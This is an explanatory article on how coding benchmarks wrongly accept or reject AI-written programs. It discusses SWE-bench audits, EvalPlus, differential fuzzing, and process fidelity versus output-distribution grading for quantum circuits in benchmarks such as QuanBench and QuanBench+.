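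Output order causes the same trouble when, for example, a task asks for the distinct words in a text and the test compares the answer with a list in the reference's order. If the order doesn't matter, the test can sort both lists before comparing them.

With decimal numbers, even the order of additions can change the output. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A test for exact equality would therefore reject a program for adding the same numbers in a different order. The usual remedy is a tolerance. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, allow a difference of 0.000001 unless the task sets its own limit. But a fixed tolerance doesn't suit numbers of every size. Near a trillion, neighbouring values in Python's standard number format are about 0.0001 apart, so even the smallest rounding difference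 exceeds that tolerance.

The time limit can also depend on the reference. Liu and colleagues give each test 200 milliseconds or four times the reference's running time, whichever is longer. This seems a reasonable way to stop programs that never finish, but a correct program can fail the test because the reference is very fast.

Occasionally a program must repeat the reference's mistakes to pass the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor's post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's "is not one of" operator worked exactly like "is one of", and the tests require this behaviour. They expect False for "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", although the statement is true. The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct program fails.

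### Why tests from real projects are often too strict

SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, takes each task from a change that developers made to a real project. OpenAI explains that a solution must pass two groups of tests. The first group fails before the developers' change and passes after it, so these tests check whether the solution solves the problem. The second group passes both before and after the change, so these tests check whether the solution has broken anything else.

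The first group of tests is usually written with the original fix, by people who already know what the fix looks like. If the fix adds a helper function, they naturally call it by name in the tests. They want to protect one particular change from future mistakes and have no reason to think about other people's designs.

A real change may also do more than the task describes. In OpenAI's example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, one change fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two. Such a program behaves differently from the reference, unlike one that only uses another function name, but it is correct by the only description the model had.

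When OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of SWE-bench's tasks in 2024, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three people rated each task and the most severe rating counted, so one reviewer could get a task flagged. This rule makes 61.1% a high estimate, but it was a sensible way to select the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, since discarding a good task does less harm than keeping a bad one.

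### What OpenAI found in 2026

The selection did not remove all the bad tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced unstated details of the implementation.
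- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The auditors picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and a test that rejects correct programs is one reason for a strong model to fail. The figure amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Tests with unstated implementation details account for about 49 tasks, or 10%. The true totals could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, though a test that o3 passes repeatedly is unlikely to reject most correct programs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites the research group's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

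If 16% of the tasks were impossible, a model could score at most about 84% by good programming alone. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures might have come from flaws in the benchmark.

But some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen the project's later history in training. An overly strict test can therefore pass a model that remembers the reference solution and fail one that works out a good solution independently.

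The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter, which used the prompts, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers formed a view of each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis.

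| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Tasks judged broken | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 138 of 500 | about 82 | 59.4% | about 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

These percentages from OpenAI cover overly strict tests, prompts that leave out required behaviour, prompts that mislead the model, and tests with such low coverage that incomplete work can pass. The agent review found low coverage to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it to be the main problem in 9.4%. If each task counts once, under its main problem, subtracting those leaves 23.3% and 24.7% for the other three defects, which make reasonable programs fail. The two reviews therefore found similar rates of unfair failure,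 and most of the gap between their totals of 27.4% and 34.1% came from lenient tests.

Here too, models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. They had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, which leaves 19.7% failing, but even the lower count classes 27.4% as broken. At least 7.7% of the benchmark must therefore have been both broken and passed. Lenient tests could explain about half of that. For the rest, the models must have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

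### Putting the details in the prompt, or taking them out of the tests

One fix is to tell the model everything the tests require, which is why SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task. The list makes the tests fairer, but the model no longer has to design the solution. In the LessWrong audit, these lists often included many details that no test checked.

In *DeepSWE*, a talk about a newer benchmark, Shi (2026) recommends the opposite approach of writing shorter prompts and testing only what a user of the code could observe. His example is `runHook`, a function that should run whatever function the caller supplies. One test supplies a function that finishes at once, and another supplies one that waits ten milliseconds and then adds a word to a list. If the word is in the list when `runHook` finishes, `runHook` waited properly, and the test passes regardless of which helper functions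 it used.

Even this test has to call `runHook` by name, so a model that named its function `executeHook` would fail. The task therefore needs to state the function's name, where to find it and how to call it. The prompt and the tests can both omit the names of functions used only inside the solution.

Datacurve, the company where Shi works, built DeepSWE from 113 new tasks instead of copying tests from existing changes. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written checks of observable behaviour. Shi reports that, in a review by human experts and a language model, DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions less often than SWE-Bench Pro's. The review measured how often the tests disagreed with a judge, which isn't quite the same as their error rate because the judge can also be wrong.

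### Wrong programs that pass

A test suite with no unfair demands can still miss mistakes. In the LessWrong audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, lenient tests were among the most common problems. One task for NodeBB, a forum program, asks for invited users to be able to register without an email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The audit may have put more weight on leniency than OpenAI did because its tasks were chosen at random, while OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are better at revealing tests that are too strict.

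HumanEval had the same weakness. One task asks for the unique elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the common elements but then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed all the original tests. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for example, it happened to return 2 and 3 in the right order. Liu and colleagues caught the bug by using [6, 8, 1] for both lists.

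The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and places each small whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 land in slots 2, 3 and 4, so they happen to come out in order. But 8 leaves a remainder of 0, so it lands in slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6.

To find more such mistakes, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that enlarges existing test suites. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It kept each new input that the task allowed and used it as a starting point for further changes. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote explicit conditions on the input, such as "n must be greater than 0". The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The 9.6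 is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 partly because four tasks check more than a hundred random inputs, which Liu and colleagues count separately.)

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the larger test suite. It gave one answer per task, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed now failed. Across 26 models, the largest relative fall was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100.

Liu and colleagues also report that the larger suite changed the ranking of some models. On the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT both scored 73.2%, and Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3%. On the larger suite, Phind scored 67.1%, WizardCoder 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. However, WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two tasks, and these scores come from a single answer per task, with randomness turned off. When the models wrote many answers to each task, their pass@1 ranking was the same on both suites,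 with Phind first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third.

Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. A reduced suite with 16.1 tests per task gave GPT-4 a score of 78.0%, close to its score on the full suite. The choice of tests mattered far more than their number. When the researchers kept just enough tests to run every branch of the code that the full suite ran, they caught only four of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs. When they kept just enough to expose every wrong program that other models had written, about 14 per task, they caught 16 of the 20. A test can run a faulty line and still get the right answer, as the set example shows, so running every part of a program is weak evidence that it is correct. Other models' mistakes seem to be a better guide to which tests to keep, at least while models tend to make similar mistakes.

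### More tests need a better reference

EvalPlus gets its expected outputs by running a reference solution, so a mistake in the reference becomes a mistake in the tests. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow.

One of them checks dates with a condition of the form "month is April, June, September or November and day < 1 or day > 30". Python groups "and" before "or", so the function rejects any date after the 30th, whatever the month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included such a date, so the bug did no harm. If EvalPlus had generated new tests from that reference, every correct program would have failed. The researchers avoided this by rewriting and testing all the reference solutions first.

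A correct reference can also lead tests to reject correct programs if the task has several right answers. In the two-index example, when a short list has only one valid pair, the only correct programs that `assert result == [0, 1]` can reject are those that return the indices in the other order. But EvalPlus repeats list items, which would soon create lists with several valid pairs. A program has to match the reference on every input, so each added input is another chance to reject it for choosing a different valid answer. With exact comparison, a larger suite lowers false acceptances but can raise false rejections.

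Property checks avoid this. A test generator can create a random list, pick two positions and set the target to the sum of their values, so an answer always exists. The check needs no reference output, and it can run on as many lists as time allows.

### Differential fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Differential fuzzing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. Suppose that the reference decides whether a year is a leap year by the full rule: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The generated program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A comparison goes like this:

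1. Decide which inputs the task allows, for example whole numbers from 1 to 4000.
2. Generate inputs from that set, at random or by changing earlier ones.
3. Run both programs on each input, with a time limit and a fresh copy of the input for each.
4. Compare the results in whatever respects matter, with a tolerance or sorting where the task permits it.
5. If the results differ, save the input so that someone can check which program is wrong. If they never differ, report how many inputs the programs agreed on.

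Here the year 1900 would reveal the difference, because the reference answers False and the generated program answers True.

Researchers score the results in different ways. Dristi and Dwyer's LoCaL labels, described in the previous section, record the share of inputs on which two programs match. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) builds on that method to check code that language models have rewritten to be faster or simpler, but counts two programs as equivalent only if they match on every input. It uses 2,000 inputs for single functions. The leap-year program matches the reference on 99.25% of years, so it would score close to 100% on the LoCaL measure but fail the stricter test if the inputs included at least one of the bad years. The stricter test is better for grading, since a program that gives wrong dates in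 1900 has a bug, however rare it is, but the share of matching inputs is more useful for measuring how serious the bug is.

One difference in behaviour proves that two programs aren't equivalent, but agreement on some inputs doesn't prove that they are. The leap-year programs disagree on 30 of the 4,000 years, or 0.75%. A suite of ten years chosen at random has a 0.9925¹⁰, or about 93%, chance of missing all 30. With 2,000 random years, the chance is about three in ten million.

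If two programs disagree on a share q of the inputs that the generator produces, N independent inputs will all miss the difference with probability (1 − q)^N. After 2,000 matches in a row, one can be 95% confident that q is below about 0.15%. But q depends on the generator, so the programs may disagree much more often in practice if real users supply inputs that the generator rarely produces.

Random inputs almost never reveal some differences. If a program goes wrong only for one particular 32-bit integer, 2,000 random integers have about a one in two million chance of including it. EvalPlus therefore begins with inputs that a language model chose after reading the reference. This helps with special cases in the reference, but not with a strange one that appears only in the generated program.

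Testing can prove that two programs are equivalent if each always gives the same answer to the same input and there are few enough inputs to run them all. The leap-year task has only 4,000, so a grader could test every one in a fraction of a second instead of taking a random sample. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to run, so certainty about all of them requires a mathematical proof.

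## The case for comparing the whole operation of a quantum circuit

A grader can work out what a small quantum circuit does to all of its infinitely many possible input states, whereas it can't test ordinary code on every pair of 64-bit numbers. The circuit's unitary matrix determines all the outputs, and a simulator can build it column by column by running the circuit on each of the 2ⁿ basis states of n qubits. Four qubits take sixteen runs. Each added qubit quadruples the number of entries in the matrix, so this works best on small circuits.

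Comparing unitaries also avoids the mistakes of comparing text. Building each CNOT from a controlled-Z gate and two H gates lowered a correct circuit's score under the adapted CodeBLEU, but it leaves the unitary exactly the same. The order of two gates on separate qubits doesn't affect the unitary either.

Comparing a circuit's whole operation can catch mistakes that a benchmark's own tests miss. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh et al., 2026) describes a task that asks for a CNOT built from iSWAP gates, which exchange two qubits and multiply the state by i if the qubits differ. Claude Opus 4.6 defined the required function twice, so Python used the second version, and the benchmark recorded a pass. The researchers compared the circuit's unitary with that of a CNOT, using each qubit in turn as the control, and found no match. A CNOT inside a larger circuit may receive any input,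 so a task like this needs a check that covers every input.

### Process fidelity

Evaluators usually turn the comparison into a score called **process fidelity**:

F = |Tr(U_ref† U_gen) / 2ⁿ|²

Here U_ref is the reference circuit's unitary, U_gen is the generated circuit's, and n is the number of qubits. As in the definition of a unitary matrix, † denotes the conjugate transpose. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's main diagonal.

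Each diagonal entry of U_ref† U_gen is the overlap between the two circuits' outputs for one basis input. The overlap is 1 if the outputs are identical and 0 if some measurement could always tell them apart. If the outputs differ only by a phase, the overlap is e^{iθ}. Dividing the trace by 2ⁿ gives the average overlap.

No overlap has an absolute value above 1, so the average can reach an absolute value of 1 only if every overlap equals the same e^{iθ}. In that case U_gen = e^{iθ}U_ref, so F is 1 exactly when the two unitaries match up to global phase.

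The gate S leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies |1⟩ by i, while RZ(π/2) multiplies |0⟩ by e^{−iπ/4} and |1⟩ by e^{iπ/4}. Since e^{iπ/4} = e^{−iπ/4} × i, RZ(π/2) is S multiplied by e^{−iπ/4}. Both overlaps and their average are therefore e^{−iπ/4}, which has absolute value 1, so F = 1. Conductor Quantum's *QCircuitEval*, another benchmark of quantum programming, also treats the two gates as the same answer.

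A relative phase does lower the score. If the reference does nothing and the generated circuit applies a Z gate, the overlaps are 1 and −1, their average is 0, and F = 0.

Ignoring global phase is safe only when the circuit is used on its own. *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence* (Nasir, Shah and Alam, 2026) gives the example of an operation that multiplies every state by −1. The operation has no detectable effect by itself, but if another qubit controls it, the −1 applies only when that qubit is 1, which is equivalent to a Z gate on the control qubit. Similarly, S and RZ(π/2) differ only by a global phase, but their controlled versions have a process fidelity of about 0.85 with each other. If a task asks for a component that other programmers may use in controlled form, the grader should compare the controlled versions.

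### A correct GHZ circuit that scores 0.25

The chain and branched circuits from the first section both prepare the four-qubit GHZ state from 0000. Each starts with H on qubit 0 and continues with three CNOTs. Write C₁ for the unitary of the chain's CNOTs, C₂ for that of the branched circuit's, and H for the Hadamard on qubit 0 with the other qubits left alone. Matrix products apply the rightmost factor first, so the two circuits are C₁H and C₂H. The trace in the formula is

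Tr(H C₁† C₂ H) = Tr(C₁† C₂ H H) = Tr(C₁† C₂).

The first step works because moving a matrix from the front of a product to the back never changes the trace. The second works because two Hadamards in a row cancel.

CNOTs only rearrange basis states, so each diagonal entry of C₁† C₂ is 1 if the two sets of CNOTs map the corresponding basis state to the same output, and 0 if they don't. The trace is the number of basis states that both sets map to the same output.

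Let the four qubits start as a, b, c and d, and write ⊕ for addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The chain's CNOTs turn them into

a, a⊕b, a⊕b⊕c, a⊕b⊕c⊕d

and the branched circuit's CNOTs turn them into

a, a⊕b, a⊕c, a⊕c⊕d.

These match exactly when b = 0, which is true of 8 of the 16 basis inputs. So F = (8/16)² = 0.25, although both circuits do the task perfectly.

The score is far worse for a true star, in which qubit 0 controls every CNOT. The star turns the last two qubits into a⊕c and a⊕d, so it agrees with the chain only when b and c are both 0. With n qubits, all the qubits except the first and last must start at 0. That is n − 2 conditions, each of which halves the number of matching inputs, so the two circuits agree on a share 1/2ⁿ⁻² of them, and

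F = (1/2ⁿ⁻²)² = 4^−(n−2).

| Qubits | Basis inputs on which chain and star agree | Process fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 of 16 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 4 of 64 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 4 of 1,024 | 0.000015 |

The task specifies one input, with every qubit at 0, while process fidelity averages over all inputs. With ten qubits, the only input that matters makes up 1/1,024 of the average. A grader could fix this by comparing only the first column of each unitary, which holds the output for that input and is the same for the chain and the star.

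Slim and colleagues left process fidelity out of QuanBench+ and compare measured outputs instead, because they argue that process fidelity penalises circuits that do what the prompt asks but differ from the reference elsewhere. One of their examples is a phase change that doesn't affect the measurement probabilities. For instance, a circuit with a Z gate added to the end of the chain prepares (|0000⟩ − |1111⟩)/√2, which still gives four zeros or four ones with equal probability, but its process fidelity with the original chain is 0. Rejecting this circuit is wrong if the task asks only for the measurement results, but right if it asks for the GHZ state itself, because the minus sign makes it a different state.

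### Wrong circuits that score above 0.99

Slim and colleagues also object that process fidelity measures average error, which can be very different from the worst error. A test based on it can therefore accept incorrect circuits, even in tasks where every input matters.

Grover's search algorithm finds an item using an oracle, a circuit that flips the sign of the target item's amplitude and leaves the others unchanged. With ten qubits there are 1,024 items. If the generated oracle is an empty circuit, it agrees with the correct one on 1,023 basis inputs and has the opposite sign on the last, so the trace is 1,023 − 1 = 1,022 and F = (1,022/1,024)², or about 0.996. An oracle that marks the wrong item has the wrong sign on two inputs and scores 0.992. A threshold of 0.99 would accept both, although a search would find nothing with the first and the wrong item with the second.

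The averaging is at fault here, since the error is present in the unitaries themselves. A grader can instead require every column to match, up to one shared phase and a small allowance for rounding. *QEncodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write oracles for ordinary search and constraint problems, similarly requires the signs to be right for every possible assignment, up to one global phase.

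### What QuanBench found

Guo and colleagues published QuanBench in October 2025. Of its 44 tasks, 32 ask for quantum algorithms, 6 for particular states, 5 for a gate built from simpler gates, and 1 for a machine learning circuit. Nine models each wrote five programs per task. The programs passed or failed on tests such as comparing measured outputs or checking the choice of gates. Guo and colleagues also calculated the process fidelity between each generated circuit and the reference, leaving out programs that failed to compile. The table gives the averages as percentages.

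| Model | Passing circuits | Failing circuits | All circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 32 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75 | 33 | 51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 72 | 10 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 28 | 47 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 65 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 8 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 | 30 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 | 41 | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49 | 51 | 50 |

For eight of the nine models, passing circuits had higher fidelity than failing ones, so the score carries some information about correctness. For the ninth, DeepSeek R1, failing circuits scored slightly higher. If fidelity measured correctness well, passing circuits would score close to 100, but no model's average was above 75.

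Guo and colleagues interpret low fidelity in passing circuits in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their discussion, they suggest that stronger models find valid constructions that differ from the reference, such as the GHZ circuits, which would make low fidelity harmless and perhaps even a sign of skill. But their summary of the same results implies that it is a weakness, because they conclude that models often achieve "surface-level functional objectives" while failing to preserve deeper quantum semantics, such as the right entanglement and the right composition of operations.

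The averages can't show which explanation is right, because both predict passing circuits with low fidelity. To decide between them, one would have to check whether each of those circuits does everything its task requires. The GHZ circuits do, so it is wrong to describe them as missing semantics. That description would fit a circuit that passes because the tests overlook a relative phase.

The results are also weak evidence that different constructions are a sign of skill. DeepSeek R1 passed 38% of the time on a single attempt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35%, yet the average fidelities of their passing circuits differed by 26 points. R1 may simply have built its circuits differently.

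Some of Guo and colleagues' explanations don't fit the formula for process fidelity. They list global phase among the reasons for low fidelity in correct circuits, but process fidelity ignores global phase. They also report circuits that had high fidelity but failed because of unnecessary gates at the beginning or end. A single extra H, X or Z gate there would reduce the fidelity of an otherwise identical circuit to 0, because each of these gates has trace 0. The extra gates in the high-fidelity failures must have had a smaller effect, as a slight rotation would, or have partly cancelled one another.

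The pass and fail labels may be unreliable too. When Seefried and colleagues audited QuanBench's current grading code in 2026, they found that its function for comparing output distributions always returned zero, the value for a perfect match. They also found that the grader for the expanded version, which has 117 tasks, loaded the tests without running them. They couldn't establish that the same code had produced earlier results, and Guo and colleagues may have used a different version in 2025. If wrong circuits passed, they probably lowered the average fidelity of the passing group. The large gaps for most models suggest that the labels weren't arbitrary, but it would be unwise to conclude much from R1's 49 and 51.

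### When a diagram fixes the circuit

Process fidelity makes more sense when the task is to reproduce an operation. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Quantum Circuit Vision*, gave models pictures of 132 quantum circuits and asked for code that builds them in Braket, Amazon's quantum programming toolkit. The circuits have one to ten qubits and range from a single Hadamard gate to error-correction codes. A diagram shows which gates act on which qubits, so a correct answer has to perform the same operation on every input. It can still use different gates if they produce the same unitary.

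The grader first checks that the code is valid Python and runs without errors. It then simulates every basis input to build the circuit's unitary and compares it with the reference unitary. Liu, Zhang and Zhang tested three Claude models with two prompts each, for 792 attempts. With the simpler prompt, Opus 4.6 passed on 78% of the circuits, Sonnet 4.6 on 77% and Haiku 4.5 on 43%. Of Opus's roughly 28 failures, 22 were programs that ran normally but had the wrong unitary, so a grader that checked only whether the code ran would have accepted them.

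Few of the 792 attempts scored near the pass mark of 0.99. Lowering the mark to 0.95 didn't change the pass rates, and only one or two attempts scored between 0.99 and 0.999. QuanBench's averages look very different, but they don't show how individual scores were spread.

We would expect this split if most errors are misread gates. If two circuits differ in one gate, everything before and after that gate cancels in the trace, as the Hadamards did in the GHZ calculation, so the score depends only on the two versions of that gate. A CNOT with its control and target swapped agrees with the original on only one of the four basis inputs, 00, so the average overlap is 0.25 however long the rest of the circuit is.

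Liu, Zhang and Zhang report this average overlap directly. Their formula is

F = |Tr(U_ref† U_gen)| / 2ⁿ

without the square that Guo and colleagues use. Both versions give 1 for a perfect match, but they differ everywhere else except at 0:

| Difference between the circuits | Without the square | With the square |
|---|---|---|
| CNOT reversed | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| CNOT missing | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chain and branched GHZ circuits | 0.50 | 0.25 |
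| Toffoli gate (a CNOT with two controls) missing | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Rotation of one qubit off by 15° | 0.991 | 0.983 |

A pass mark of 0.99 without the square is therefore equivalent to about 0.98 with it. At a pass mark of 0.99, a rotation that is wrong by 15° would pass under the formula in *Quantum Circuit Vision* but fail under QuanBench's. The clean split suggests that such errors were rare in these 792 attempts. They could be more common in tasks where a model must calculate the angles itself, and the choice of formula could then change the results.

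Relatively few tasks require a complete operation. In QCircuitEval, only 6 of the 58 core tasks have a full unitary as the target, and most of the rest require a particular state or distribution of measurement results. In QuanBench, the clearest cases are the five tasks about building a gate.

### What a single unitary can't describe

Some correct programs have no unitary to compare. Suppose a program measures a qubit partway through and, if the result is 1, applies an X gate, which swaps 0 and 1. The qubit ends at 0 whether it started as 0 or 1. No unitary can do this, because a unitary turns two different basis states into states that a measurement could tell apart. Measurements at the end are easier to handle, since the grader can remove them before it computes the unitary.

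Nasir and colleagues warn that averaging over measurement results isn't enough either. Suppose two qubits are in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and a program measures the first and stores the result, while a faulty version stores the opposite result. In both versions, the second qubit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the averages match. But the faulty version's stored bit never equals the second qubit, so any later gate that depends on that bit will act in the wrong cases. The grader has to compare each stored result together with the quantum state that accompanies it.

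Spare qubits (ancillas) cause a different problem. *Parameterized equivalence checking of quantum circuit generators via weighted automata* (2026) gives two versions of the oracle for the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm, which finds a hidden string of bits. The oracle must flip the sign of any input that has a 1 in an odd number of the positions where the hidden string has a 1. One version puts a spare qubit into the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, in which flipping the qubit multiplies the whole state by −1. It then applies a CNOT to the spare qubit from each relevant qubit and returns the spare qubit to |0⟩. The other version needs no spare qubit, because a Z gate on each relevant qubit has the same effect.

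For a three-bit string, the first version has a 16 × 16 unitary and the second an 8 × 8 one, so the process fidelity formula doesn't apply. Adding an idle qubit to the smaller circuit makes the sizes match, but then F is only 0.25 for any hidden string that contains a 1. The circuits agree on every input in which the spare qubit starts at 0, as it always does when they are run. F is low because it also counts the inputs in which that qubit starts at 1. On half of those, the circuits have opposite signs, which cancel the other half in the average.

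QEncodeBench avoids this by judging an oracle only with its spare qubits starting at 0. The grader also needs a rule for their final state. Nasir and colleagues explain that if the program discards the spare qubits, the grader should compare what happens to the remaining qubits. Requiring the spare qubits to return to 0 is an extra condition, which matters if another part of the program will reuse them.

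A unitary also depends on the order of the qubits. Suppose the reference and the generated program both contain a single CNOT from qubit 0 to qubit 1, but the grader writes qubit 0 on the left for one and on the right for the other. One matrix then looks like a reversed CNOT, and a correct answer gets a process fidelity of 0.0625. Guo and colleagues mention qubit order as one reason some passing circuits had low fidelity.

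If a compiler has moved the qubits and recorded where they went, the grader can undo the move before comparing. Without a record, it could try every order and accept any match, but then it would also accept a program that reversed the control and target. Conductor Quantum states the order in the prompt and doesn't rearrange the qubits afterwards to find a match.

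## The case for comparing measured outputs

The user of a quantum program usually sees only the bit strings it returns. A grader can therefore ignore the unitary and compare **output distributions**, the probabilities of the bit strings each circuit produces when measured. In QuanBench+ (April 2026), Slim and colleagues judge a circuit only by whether it gives the measurement statistics that the prompt requires, and call this "task success".

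By this standard, the ten-qubit chain and star circuits from the previous section are both correct, despite their tiny process fidelity. A program that uses spare qubits or measures a qubit partway through also has an output distribution, even when it has no unitary to compare.

Comparing output distributions also takes less computing. Merilehto (2026), in *Generative AI for Quantum Circuits and Quantum Code*, notes that simulating one input takes memory proportional to 2ⁿ for n qubits, while comparing whole unitaries scales as 4ⁿ. For 20 qubits, that is about a million numbers versus a trillion. A real quantum computer returns only bit strings, so a test on hardware has to compare measured outputs. Such tests are rare. Merilehto reviewed 13 AI systems that write quantum circuits or code and found none whose developers reported running the results on a quantum computer as part of the evaluation.

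### Four measures of distance

Distributions estimated from a limited number of runs almost never match exactly, so the grader needs a measure of distance and a cut-off. Here P(x) is the probability of bit string x in the target distribution, Q(x) is its probability in the generated circuit's distribution, and Σ is a sum over all bit strings.

**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

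D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value. If the target includes an outcome that the generated circuit never produces, the divergence is infinite, however rare that outcome is.

The **total variation distance** between two distributions P and Q is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. If an outcome with 1% probability disappears and that probability moves to other outcomes, the distance is 0.01.

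**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

M is above 0 wherever P or Q is, so an outcome missing from one of them can't make the result infinite. Dividing the result by ln 2 and taking the square root gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

The **Hellinger fidelity** of two distributions P and Q is (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))². It equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. An outcome missing from one distribution adds nothing to the sum, so losing a rare one lowers the fidelity only slightly. The Hellinger infidelity is 1 minus the fidelity.

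### How QuanBench+ grades a circuit

Slim and colleagues started from QuanBench's 44 tasks and dropped two that they couldn't grade reliably. Each of the remaining 42 comes in three versions, for Qiskit, PennyLane and Google's toolkit Cirq. They had to edit three prompts. One hadn't made clear that the program should measure every qubit, and measuring only some of them changes the output distribution even when the circuit is correct.

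The grading has four steps:

1. Extract the code from the model's answer and run it.
2. If the task has a definite answer, check it directly. Otherwise, list the probability of every bit string.
3. Add a small constant ε to every probability in both distributions, then rescale each distribution so that it adds up to 1. This step, called smoothing, keeps the KL divergence finite.
4. Calculate the divergence from the reference distribution P to the generated distribution Q, and accept the circuit if it is below 0.05.

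The threshold of 0.05 allows for **shot noise**. Each run of the circuit, called a shot, returns one bit string, and the observed frequencies of these strings vary from batch to batch, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 500 heads.

To measure this variation, Slim and colleagues ran each probabilistic task's reference circuit 1,000 times, getting a distribution each time. They averaged the 1,000 distributions to get a target, calculated the divergence between each distribution and the target, and pooled the results from all the tasks. The 99.7th percentile was 0.048, which they rounded up to 0.05. They included no incorrect circuits, so the calibration limits how often a correct circuit fails by chance but doesn't measure how many incorrect circuits pass.

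They tested twelve models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of them passed, first with a single answer and then with up to five chances to repair it. For each repair, they gave the model the error message or the function that had produced a wrong answer.

| Model | Qiskit | Cirq | PennyLane | Qiskit, repaired | Cirq, repaired | PennyLane, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 54.8 | 40.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
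| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 33.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2 | 35.7 | 26.2 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45.2 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 19.0 |

One Qiskit task is worth 2.4 points, so Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by a single task. DeepSeek Chat's Qiskit score fell by one task after repairs, which shouldn't happen if only failed answers get another chance. The scores before and after repairs may come from separate runs, and a difference of one task probably means little.

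The top two models date from late 2025, and newer ones do much better on similar tasks. Conductor Quantum reports scores above 90% on the core of its own benchmark.

Most models did best in Qiskit and worst in PennyLane. Since the tasks are the same, Slim and colleagues conclude that performance still depends heavily on toolkit-specific knowledge. They attribute 46.7% of the 977 first-attempt failures to wrong answers and 25.0% to logic errors. They don't report checking whether any rejected circuits were correct, so the share of false rejections is unknown.

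### Testing the threshold

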